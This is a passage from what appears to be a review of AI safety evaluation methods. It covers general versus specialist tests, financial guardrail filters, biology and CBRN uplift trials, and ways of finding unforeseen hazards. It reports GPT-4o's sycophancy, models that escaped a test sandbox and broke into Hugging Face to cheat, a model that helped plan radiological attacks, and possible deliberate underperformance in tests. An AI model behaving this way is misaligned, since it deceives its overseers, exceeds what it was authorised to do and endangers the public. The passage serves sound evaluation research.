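- Safety covers refusing harmful requests, redirecting students constructively and answering innocent questions that sound alarming.
- Basic education covers explaining ideas, writing questions, planning lessons and tutoring a simulated student.
- High-level cultivation covers judgements about what would best help a student develop.

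General capability had a correlation of −0.35 with safety, so more capable models tended to be slightly less safe. Of the nine models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on general capability and lowest on safety. Basic education had a much stronger negative correlation with safety, −0.83. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse may reduce the openness that good teaching requires.

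With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.82 to 0.41, so the true relationship could be positive. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving out the two education models, which have low general scores, changes the correlation from −0.35 to −0.68.

Different national rules explain part of the pattern. The refusal questions include topics that are sensitive in Chinese schools but not necessarily elsewhere. The three American models refused 40% to 50% of the requests that a model should refuse under the test's rules, while three of the four general Chinese models refused about 95% or more. The gap was much larger on the region-specific topics than on requests that would be harmful anywhere, though the Chinese models refused more of both. The American models also had the three highest scores for basic education.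 The strong negative correlation between safety and teaching could therefore come largely from differences between the two groups of developers rather than from a direct conflict between refusing and teaching.

This result is not fair evidence that the general test missed a hazard. A mathematics exam cannot measure whether a model follows a school system's rules about sensitive topics, and an American model that ignores Chinese rules may be behaving as its developer intended. The general score was a better guide to educational judgement (a correlation of 0.69) than to basic teaching (0.39), though the basic teaching score rests on only 45 tasks per model.

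Neither education model led either of the teaching tests, whereas the clinical tools led in NOHARM. Jiang and colleagues propose that specialised training works best where someone can check the answers, which is difficult for a judgement about what a struggling student needs. The education models were also built from an older general model, so newer general models may have overtaken them.

### Financial services

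In finance, the closest comparison involves general-purpose filters, the outer layer of a model's safeguards, rather than general capability tests. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Bloomberg, tested four such filters in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025). They used questions that people had written while trying to make financial AI systems misbehave. Trained reviewers had labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 questions as unsafe.

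With their standard settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe questions and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of a separate set of ordinary business questions. In finance, "unsafe" includes some questions that are harmless in most conversations. For example, if someone asks whether to buy a particular fund today, a financial firm may break the law if its system answers without meeting the rules on investment advice. Nearly all the filters let such questions through.

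The filters' developers had concentrated on subjects such as violence, hate speech and sexual content, so many of these failures were outside the filters' intended job. But Gehrmann and colleagues also examined a category the filters were supposed to cover, which included violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe questions that a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

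| Filter | F1 on its developer's own test | F1 on similar risks in the financial data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Here the general tools missed hazards they were meant to detect. The categories do not match perfectly, but the researchers judged that the mismatch could not explain most of the fall. The ranking also reversed, so a bank that chose the filter with the best published score would have chosen the one that performed worst of the three on its own data. The filters still caught most questions that closely resembled their training examples, such as explicit requests for help with a crime.

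The researchers then tried to adapt the general filters to finance by adding descriptions of the financial risks to their instructions. ShieldGemma improved the most, catching 35% of unsafe questions instead of 10%, but it also flagged 33% of the ordinary business questions. If 100 of every 10,000 questions were unsafe, it would catch 35 of them and wrongly flag more than 3,200 safe ones. The researchers suspect that training had fixed the filters' original categories too firmly for new instructions to change them.

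## Trials that measure what people can do with AI help

Most of the tests described so far grade what a model writes or does by itself. If the danger is that a model might help someone do harm, even a specialist test is only a proxy, because the person still has to ask useful questions, notice bad advice and carry out the work. Results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) show that models can troubleshoot experiments in written questions better than most virologists, but not that a beginner with a model can get an experiment to work. To find out which tests predict whether a beginner will succeed, researchers have to measure what people achieve with a model's help.

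### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources. Researchers usually measure it by randomly assigning volunteers either to a group that can use AI or to a control group that has only ordinary resources such as search engines. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other. Assessors then score what each person produced, ideally without knowing who had AI.

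Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing the AI alone as well, to check whether people add anything to its answers. They measure uplift with a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 10% of beginners complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible.

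Such a trial is still a proxy, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon and have to choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use AI tools after hours, especially if they can earn a bonus for doing well.

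### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran an unusually large trial of this kind in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

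The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these companies' models because they did well on specialist biology tests such as VCT.

The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Three of them formed the core of the trial:

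- Cell culture meant keeping human cells alive while moving them to fresh containers three times.
- Molecular cloning meant assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA.
- Virus production meant making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

Participants also had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately and work out how much RNA a sample contained. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

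The completion rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the paper. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
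| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the trial's main measure. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, so one more success with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the order. Before the trial, the researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish all three tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

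Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less convincing than a planned one, but it is still fairly good evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial might need to detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

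The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers made several comparisons, and this one left out people who had stopped attending.

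Participants used the models differently from how a tester would. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although more than two thirds of VCT's questions include one. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

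One explanation for the weak result was that the models provided enough information but the participants lacked the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. The molecular cloning figures seemed to support this explanation. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the correct DNA, but only 12 of them produced both plasmids. Nearly everyone therefore appeared to have a good plan, and most appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench.

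Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The study was a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, four had the right DNA but the wrong method for joining it, and only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

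Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Choosing the DNA takes no manual skill, since people can find the answer by comparing sequences on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed them producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials.

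Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier, but it still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate among those 29 may overstate how well everyone else would have done with a workable plan, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. These counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether bad advice led people to make worse choices than they would have made with the internet alone.

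The distinction matters for predicting the effect of newer models because knowing more biology can stop a model from recommending the wrong DNA but cannot make a beginner less clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written prompts much better, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. However, they compared the models' advice, so their results cannot show how many more beginners would succeed.

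The reanalysis also helps explain why VCT scores had raised expectations so high. Virologists wrote the questions, so each one contains the right technical terms and the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details to mention, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may be better at predicting how much a model helps an expert than how much it helps a beginner.

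VCT also covered a narrower subject than the trial. It excluded general molecular and cell biology, which covers much of what participants had to do in cell culture and cloning. A high score was therefore good evidence that a model could troubleshoot virology experiments, but weaker evidence that it could help with other parts of the procedure, such as choosing pieces of DNA for a plasmid.

### Much larger gains at a computer

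*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used models of the same generation but reached a very different result when people worked only at a computer. It gave questions from eight biology test sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, each with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

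AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be an odds ratio, since 17% is about 3.4 times 5%. The table lists some of the individual results alongside those from the laboratory.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
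| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long-form virology (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Cell culture in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The first two rows show large gains, but on the same specialist tests that evaluators give to models. A beginner who copied a model's answers would get the model's score. These gains show that people can get good answers from a model, but they cannot show that scores on these tests predict anything else.

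These trials give some idea of how much of a model's ability is lost when a person uses it, even on tests that involve no lab work. On VCT, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, better than the experts' 22.2% but far below the 43.8% that o3 scored alone. On routine molecular biology, beginners with AI scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for models alone and 32.5% for experts.

Beginners with AI beat the best model on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, so the result is hard to trust.

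The long-form virology task, which asked for a detailed design, showed no gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave participants the most important research paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The task is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help people plan laboratory work.

Safeguards seem to have been little obstacle in the study. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

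### Amazon's studies of its Nova models

Amazon used the term "uplift studies" in its safety report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), but the biology study it describes had no participants trying to do a task and no control group. The security consultancy Nemesys Insights selected 120 prompts and had three experts grade each of the model's responses. Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

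Experts graded the model's advice, but without a control group the test cannot show whether a search engine would have helped as much. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's danger threshold for biology.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study of a later Amazon model. Nearly 800 people took part, and Nemesys was again involved. The model gave participants meaningful help in planning attacks with radioactive material, and Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. The study found that the model was below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

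*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the same study. Participants knew a little of the relevant science and had to write an attack plan for a fictional scenario. One group planned without AI and then revised its plans with AI. A second group never had AI, and a third had it from the start. The researchers could therefore measure how much AI helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Nobody carried out a plan, so the study could detect bad advice but not clumsy laboratory work.

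The specialist tests would have predicted these results poorly. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on VCT, above the virologists' average, yet the study found no material uplift in biology. It found uplift only in radiological weapons, but the automated tests that Amazon reports in this area concentrate on biology and chemistry, so a regulator who relied on them would have worried less about radiological weapons than about other fields.

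That comparison has limits. A finding of no material uplift means only that any improvement was too small or too uncertain to pass the study's threshold. VCT also tests troubleshooting, which may contribute little to the grade for a written plan. Still, the mismatch shows that specialist tests are not enough if they cover the wrong specialities.

### When a specialist test overstates a hazard

These results complicate the comparison between general and specialist tests, because evaluators often treat the specialist result as the truth, and a warning from the specialist test alone may be a false alarm. Suppose VCT had given a warning about the models of mid-2025 and a general test had not. An evaluator who trusted VCT would say that the general test had missed a hazard. An evaluator who relied on the Active Site trial might say that the general test was right to give no warning, at least for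 beginners working in a laboratory.

The trial was too small to show that the VCT results were a false alarm. It also did not rule out that the same models substantially helped experts, or beginners who were better at using them. Nor does it particularly support general tests, since nobody showed that they would have predicted the result any better.

As with WMDP, low scores on specialist biology tests are easier to interpret than high ones. In an article for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors explains that companies could once help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Leading models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer help rule out danger.

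Laboratory and computer trials have not yet settled whether general or specialist scores better predict uplift. Participants in both the Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study could switch between several models, so the results cannot be matched to a single model's score. For example, Epoch AI's general index sets GPT-5 at 150 by definition, but Active Site's participants could use GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The trial provides at best one result for one mixture of models, and comparing predictors requires many results.

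Vaccaro and colleagues propose building up such a collection. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from several test scores:

U = b₁B₁ + b₂B₂ + … + bₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on a test, and each b is how much uplift changes with that score. If B₁ were a general score and B₂ a virology score, b₂ would measure the virology test's incremental validity, meaning what it adds to the general score in predicting uplift.

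Estimating b₂ well would take many trials. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.875, as Ren and colleagues found for general ability and hazardous biology knowledge, the uncertainty about each coefficient would be about 2.1 times as large as with unrelated scores (1/√(1 − 0.875²)), so researchers would need more than four times as many trials for the same precision. A more efficient trial would randomly assign people to models with similar general scores but very different virology scores. If people using the model with the higher virology score succeeded more often, that would be direct evidence that the specialist test detected something the general one missed.

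### How far a result can support a claim about risk

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety tests need the same scrutiny as any other experiment, including asking what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports. For example, choosing the capital of Laos from four options is different from remembering it unaided. In biology, finding an error planted in a published procedure is not direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment. ProtocolQA, which tests this kind of error-finding, was among the tests Active Site used to choose its models and Amazon used to assess its own.

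Batalis does not conclude that the tests are bad. A well-made test can still fail to support a broader claim, and knowing the limits of the evidence helps researchers decide what to measure next. The same caution applies to trials, since Active Site measured only what beginners could do in a fully equipped laboratory with the models available in one summer.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner's (2026) review of the field, focuses mainly on the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Some of that gap remains even after a trial with people. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and participants completed the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. A risk estimate would also have to include how many people want to cause an outbreak and how likely someone is to stop them.

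One objection to waiting for trials is that their results will always describe old models. METR's article reports that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and its results appeared six months after the last session. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored far higher on VCT than o3 had. The trial may therefore show that VCT overstated the hazard in 2025, but it cannot show that VCT still does.

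Trials may also underestimate what a model makes possible. METR's article points out that people can take a long time to learn to use a new model well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A determined attacker would have more time to learn than Active Site's participants, who could not study or practise outside the sessions.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is more than the estimated $0.4 million for creating VCT but less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The article proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests, which companies would still run on every new model. If a trial found more uplift than the tests had suggested, the company could strengthen its safeguards. That would not work for open-weight models, because a developer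 cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

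## How to build a set of tests that covers both

A trial with volunteers takes months, and developers release new models every few weeks, so most models will never go through one. General tests take much less time but cannot distinguish one hazard from another. Evaluators can give the quick tests to every model and keep the slow ones for a few, but they have to decide in advance which hazards to test for and which results should lead to more testing.

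### Start from the harm

Evaluators need a threat model before they choose a test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, compares an attack to climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the skills, money, materials and access the actor needs to reach it. Most actors start with some of these. A trained virologist with a laboratory may lack only advice about a failed experiment, but the same advice would not be enough for a beginner without a laboratory.

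The comparison also explains why an impressive skill may not be a hazard. For example, a model can write propaganda in bulk, but the propagandist still needs an audience. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harm, the actor, what the actor already has, and the obstacle the model removes. They should also record how much faster, larger, more reliable or harder to detect the attack becomes, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

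For a small criminal group that wants to take over a company's network, the list of abilities might look like this:

| Ability the attack requires | A test that measures it |
|---|---|
| Knowing how common attacks work | WMDP's hacking questions |
| Finding an unknown flaw | FrontierCyber |
| Turning a known flaw into a working attack | Moonshot's internal test on recent flaws |
| Linking many steps together | AISI's cyber ranges |
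| Escaping the notice of a security team | None of these, since nobody was defending AISI's hardest network |

Evaluators who started from their existing tests could easily overlook the last row. Amazon's automated tests of Nova 2.0 Lite had a similar gap for radiological weapons.

General ability contributes to every row of the table, so a rise in it is a reason to recheck all of them.

### Decide when to test more deeply

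The European Union's Code of Practice already separates light tests from deep ones. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the Code voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose and justify beforehand. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. Worrying results lead to broader or deeper testing, and every model goes through a full assessment before release.

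A general index works well as one of these triggers because it is cheap to run and covers abilities that every attack needs, but the threshold for retesting has to be low. A company that repeated its deep tests after every five-point gain on Epoch AI's index would have skipped GPT-6 Astra, which scored only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol but was far better at hacking. A two-point threshold would have led the company to test Astra. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that threshold would require new tests about every seven weeks.

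Specialised training, new tools and the release of downloadable weights should also trigger testing, even if the general score stays the same. The Foundation-Sec models gained security expertise with little change in most general scores, and access to a medical library can change a model's advice without changing the model itself.

A further precaution is to run a short specialist test at every checkpoint. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 40%, the score has a standard error of about five points. That is too imprecise to compare two similar models but precise enough to detect a jump of 16 points.

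If specialists test only the models that a trigger selects, nobody learns how many hazardous models the trigger misses. Evaluators could estimate this by giving the full tests to a random sample of the unselected models. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if tests of 20 models found no hazard, about 14% of the unselected models could still be hazardous.

The Code also requires companies to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. An example framework by METR (2025), based largely on the Code, adds safety margins in case a dangerous ability arrives earlier than forecast.

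### Move from knowledge to practice

The deeper tests also run from cheap to expensive, starting with knowledge questions, then long tasks that the model carries out alone, then trials with people. If a model scores low at an early stage, testers can skip the later ones, provided that they have drawn out the model's full ability.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how a company applied the first two stages. Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta wanted to release the model's weights, so it compared the model with three others that anyone could already download: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

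The biology tests came in three categories. Public tests included WMDP. Private dual-use tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covered skills useful in both ordinary research and an attack. Private high-risk tests followed the work an attacker would have to do. For Meta's own tests in this last category, outside experts replaced dangerous organisms with proxies with similar properties but less potential for harm. They wrote 60 detailed protocols for 15 of these proxies, and those protocols became the basis for 400 multiple-choice questions.

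| Test | Category | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP biology | Public | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| VCT, text only | Private, dual-use | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | Private, high-risk | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| Meta's protocol questions | Private, high-risk | 43.6% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 50.3% |

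Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b look identical on the public questions, but they are 13 points apart on VCT, slightly more than chance would easily explain with 101 questions. An evaluator who used only the public test would have missed this difference.

The models ranked differently on the hacking quiz and the practical exercises. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on WMDP's hacking questions, at 70.5%, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, at 61.4%. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Llama 4 Maverick solved seven. The difference is small, and Llama 4 Maverick did better on another practical test, so the results don't show which model is better at hacking. None of the four models took over any of ten practice machines, even though the testers told them what kinds of flaw to look for and helped them past steps they had failed.

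Meta also ran common general capability benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its testing software was not lowering their scores. A low hazard score is hard to trust if the model does worse than usual at ordinary tasks in the same software.

Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available. It could not have argued that the model knew less than specialists, because the model's scores on VCT and HPCT were about the same as those of human experts. The comparison models all dated from 2025, which made the test stricter, since newer models would have set a higher baseline for risk. But if every company argues this way, each release can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and after ten releases the accepted level of risk may be much higher.

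The assessment also left out retraining. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but anyone who downloads the weights can hire an expert or become one. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained a copy of it to be more dangerous, and Meta says it intends to try this in future.

Meta ran no trials with people. Such trials can also start with a cheaper version in which volunteers only write a plan. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work. A laboratory trial may therefore be unnecessary if a planning trial finds no uplift, but it is still needed if the planning trial finds some.

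### Use residuals to guide the effort

Evaluators can compare a model's score on each specialist test with the score predicted from its general ability, using a line fitted to earlier models. For example, the line might predict 40% on a virology test, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 6 points.

A model that scores 56% is 16 points above its prediction, or about 2.7 standard deviations. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, only about one model in 260 would do that well by chance. The evaluators should first check for a trivial explanation, such as leaked questions or options that give away the answer, and repeat the test with new questions. If the high score persists, the model has an unexpected ability in a hazardous field, and the evaluators should give it the long practical tests immediately, even if its general score is unremarkable.

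If it scores 25% instead, it is 15 points below its prediction. This could be good news, but only if the model really lacks the knowledge. The evaluators have several possibilities to check:

- The developer may have filtered the subject out of the training text. The developer can say so, and a short period of retraining helps to test the claim, because O'Brien and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge returns quickly while missing knowledge does not.
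- The model may be refusing. Counting outright refusals is not enough. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a hacking exercise without attempting it, which may help explain why it solved none of Cybench's hard exercises. A variant without safeguards gives a clearer answer.
- The testers may have drawn out too little of the model's ability. They can give it more time, better tools and different prompts. Meta found that Code World Model did best on written biology questions with no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually come before a user's question), and that it and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes put their answers in the wrong format.

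The Code of Practice requires the last of these checks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. They must also minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by doing badly on purpose.

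How much reasoning to allow depends on what the test is for. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, and safe behaviour at the lowest settings, which most users get. Using a single setting for both would have made one of the measurements misleading.

The predicted score is itself uncertain, especially for a frontier model that lies beyond the earlier models used to fit the line. With n earlier models and a new one whose general score is z standard deviations from their average, the uncertainty is

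spread of prediction = s√(1 + 1/n + z²/(n − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals. If s is 6 and z is 2, the spread is about 6.7 points with 20 earlier models but 8.9 with five. In the second case, a score of 56% is only 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction and much less surprising.

Running more tests also produces more surprising scores by chance. If the prediction errors are unrelated, a company that runs 20 specialist tests and investigates every score more than two standard deviations from its prediction will flag at least one score by chance in about 60% of models. The first response to a flagged score should therefore be quick, such as reading a sample of answers.

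A model can be dangerous even if its residual is near zero. For example, if experts consider a score of 60% or higher dangerous, a model that was predicted to score 80% and does so is dangerous, even though its residual is zero. The score itself should determine the safeguards, and the residual helps evaluators decide what to investigate further.

### Look for hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to specialist tests is that they can find only the hazards that experts have imagined. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested for known risks with predetermined prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of a known risk, and five took up problems that researchers had documented but seldom treated as safety problems. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

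Company policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

General tests have the advantage of not depending on a list of hazards, but they offer little help in finding hazards. A record score in mathematics shows that a model has improved, but not what harm it could now do. People have to do some of the searching by using the model without a fixed set of questions and noticing when something is wrong.

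OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company overruled such people when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

Before the launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. A small group of users had also tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh these testers' unease against the good results, and it launched the update.

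The trial with users was very unlikely to catch this hazard, because a sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear and so can be expected to get good ratings. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. A measure of how much people like a model will tend to reward sycophancy, however many people take part.

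The episode is weaker evidence about unimagined hazards than it first seems. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the launch process did not include a test for it. An ordinary expert-designed test might have caught the problem. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happened with most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence that it was harmful.

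OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when the measurements look good. If two testers independently think something is wrong, a company could also give specialists a few days to work out what it might be and write a test for it. That would be far less disruptive than withdrawing an update from everyone who uses ChatGPT, and would show over time how often the testers are right.

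The same approach works in biology. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of how two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, like a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas, and judged the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. This is reassuring, but it is the opinion of two people, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI is keeping the details secret for safety reasons.

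Another answer to the objection is to test the abilities a researcher would need to discover any new hazard. OpenAI tried two such tests on GPT-6.2 Astra. Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, and the model estimated the probability of each. In EUREKA-Bench, a model develops new computational methods for problems such as predicting how stable a protein is. Graders score each method's accuracy and novelty separately, so a standard method that works well does not get credit for originality.

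OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. These tests fall somewhere between general and specialist ones, because biologists have to supply the problems but the tests do not assume any particular attack. A company therefore could not tell from a high score which safeguard to add.

Both tests are exploratory, and Bio-Probe is very small. A model that predicted 15 of the 21 results correctly would score 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 89%, so it might be no better than a coin toss. Scoring the probabilities gives somewhat more information than counting right answers, but 21 results are too few to tell similar models apart. For another exploratory test, which simulated several weeks of laboratory work, OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying.

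Tests based on real incidents can fill some of the remaining gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

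GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test and trained the model after learning what had gone wrong, so the model may behave worse in situations less like the incident. The incident also shows that testing for dangerous abilities can be dangerous, and that the strongest models need secure isolation while specialists test them.

### Cost, secrecy and worn-out questions

Writing a specialist test costs far more than running it. Meta's three practical hacking tests contained 62 exercises, with ten attempts of up to 15 minutes each. That adds up to at most 155 hours of testing per model, which can be split across many computers. The questions cost the same to write whether one company uses them or twenty do. This is a good argument for sharing tests between companies and for public funding of expensive facilities, such as secure cyber ranges and biological laboratories,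 as CSIS recommends.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Some of the flaws had been public long enough that the models might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI also tested the models on newer flaws. On flaws from June to August 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a summary by the company noze.

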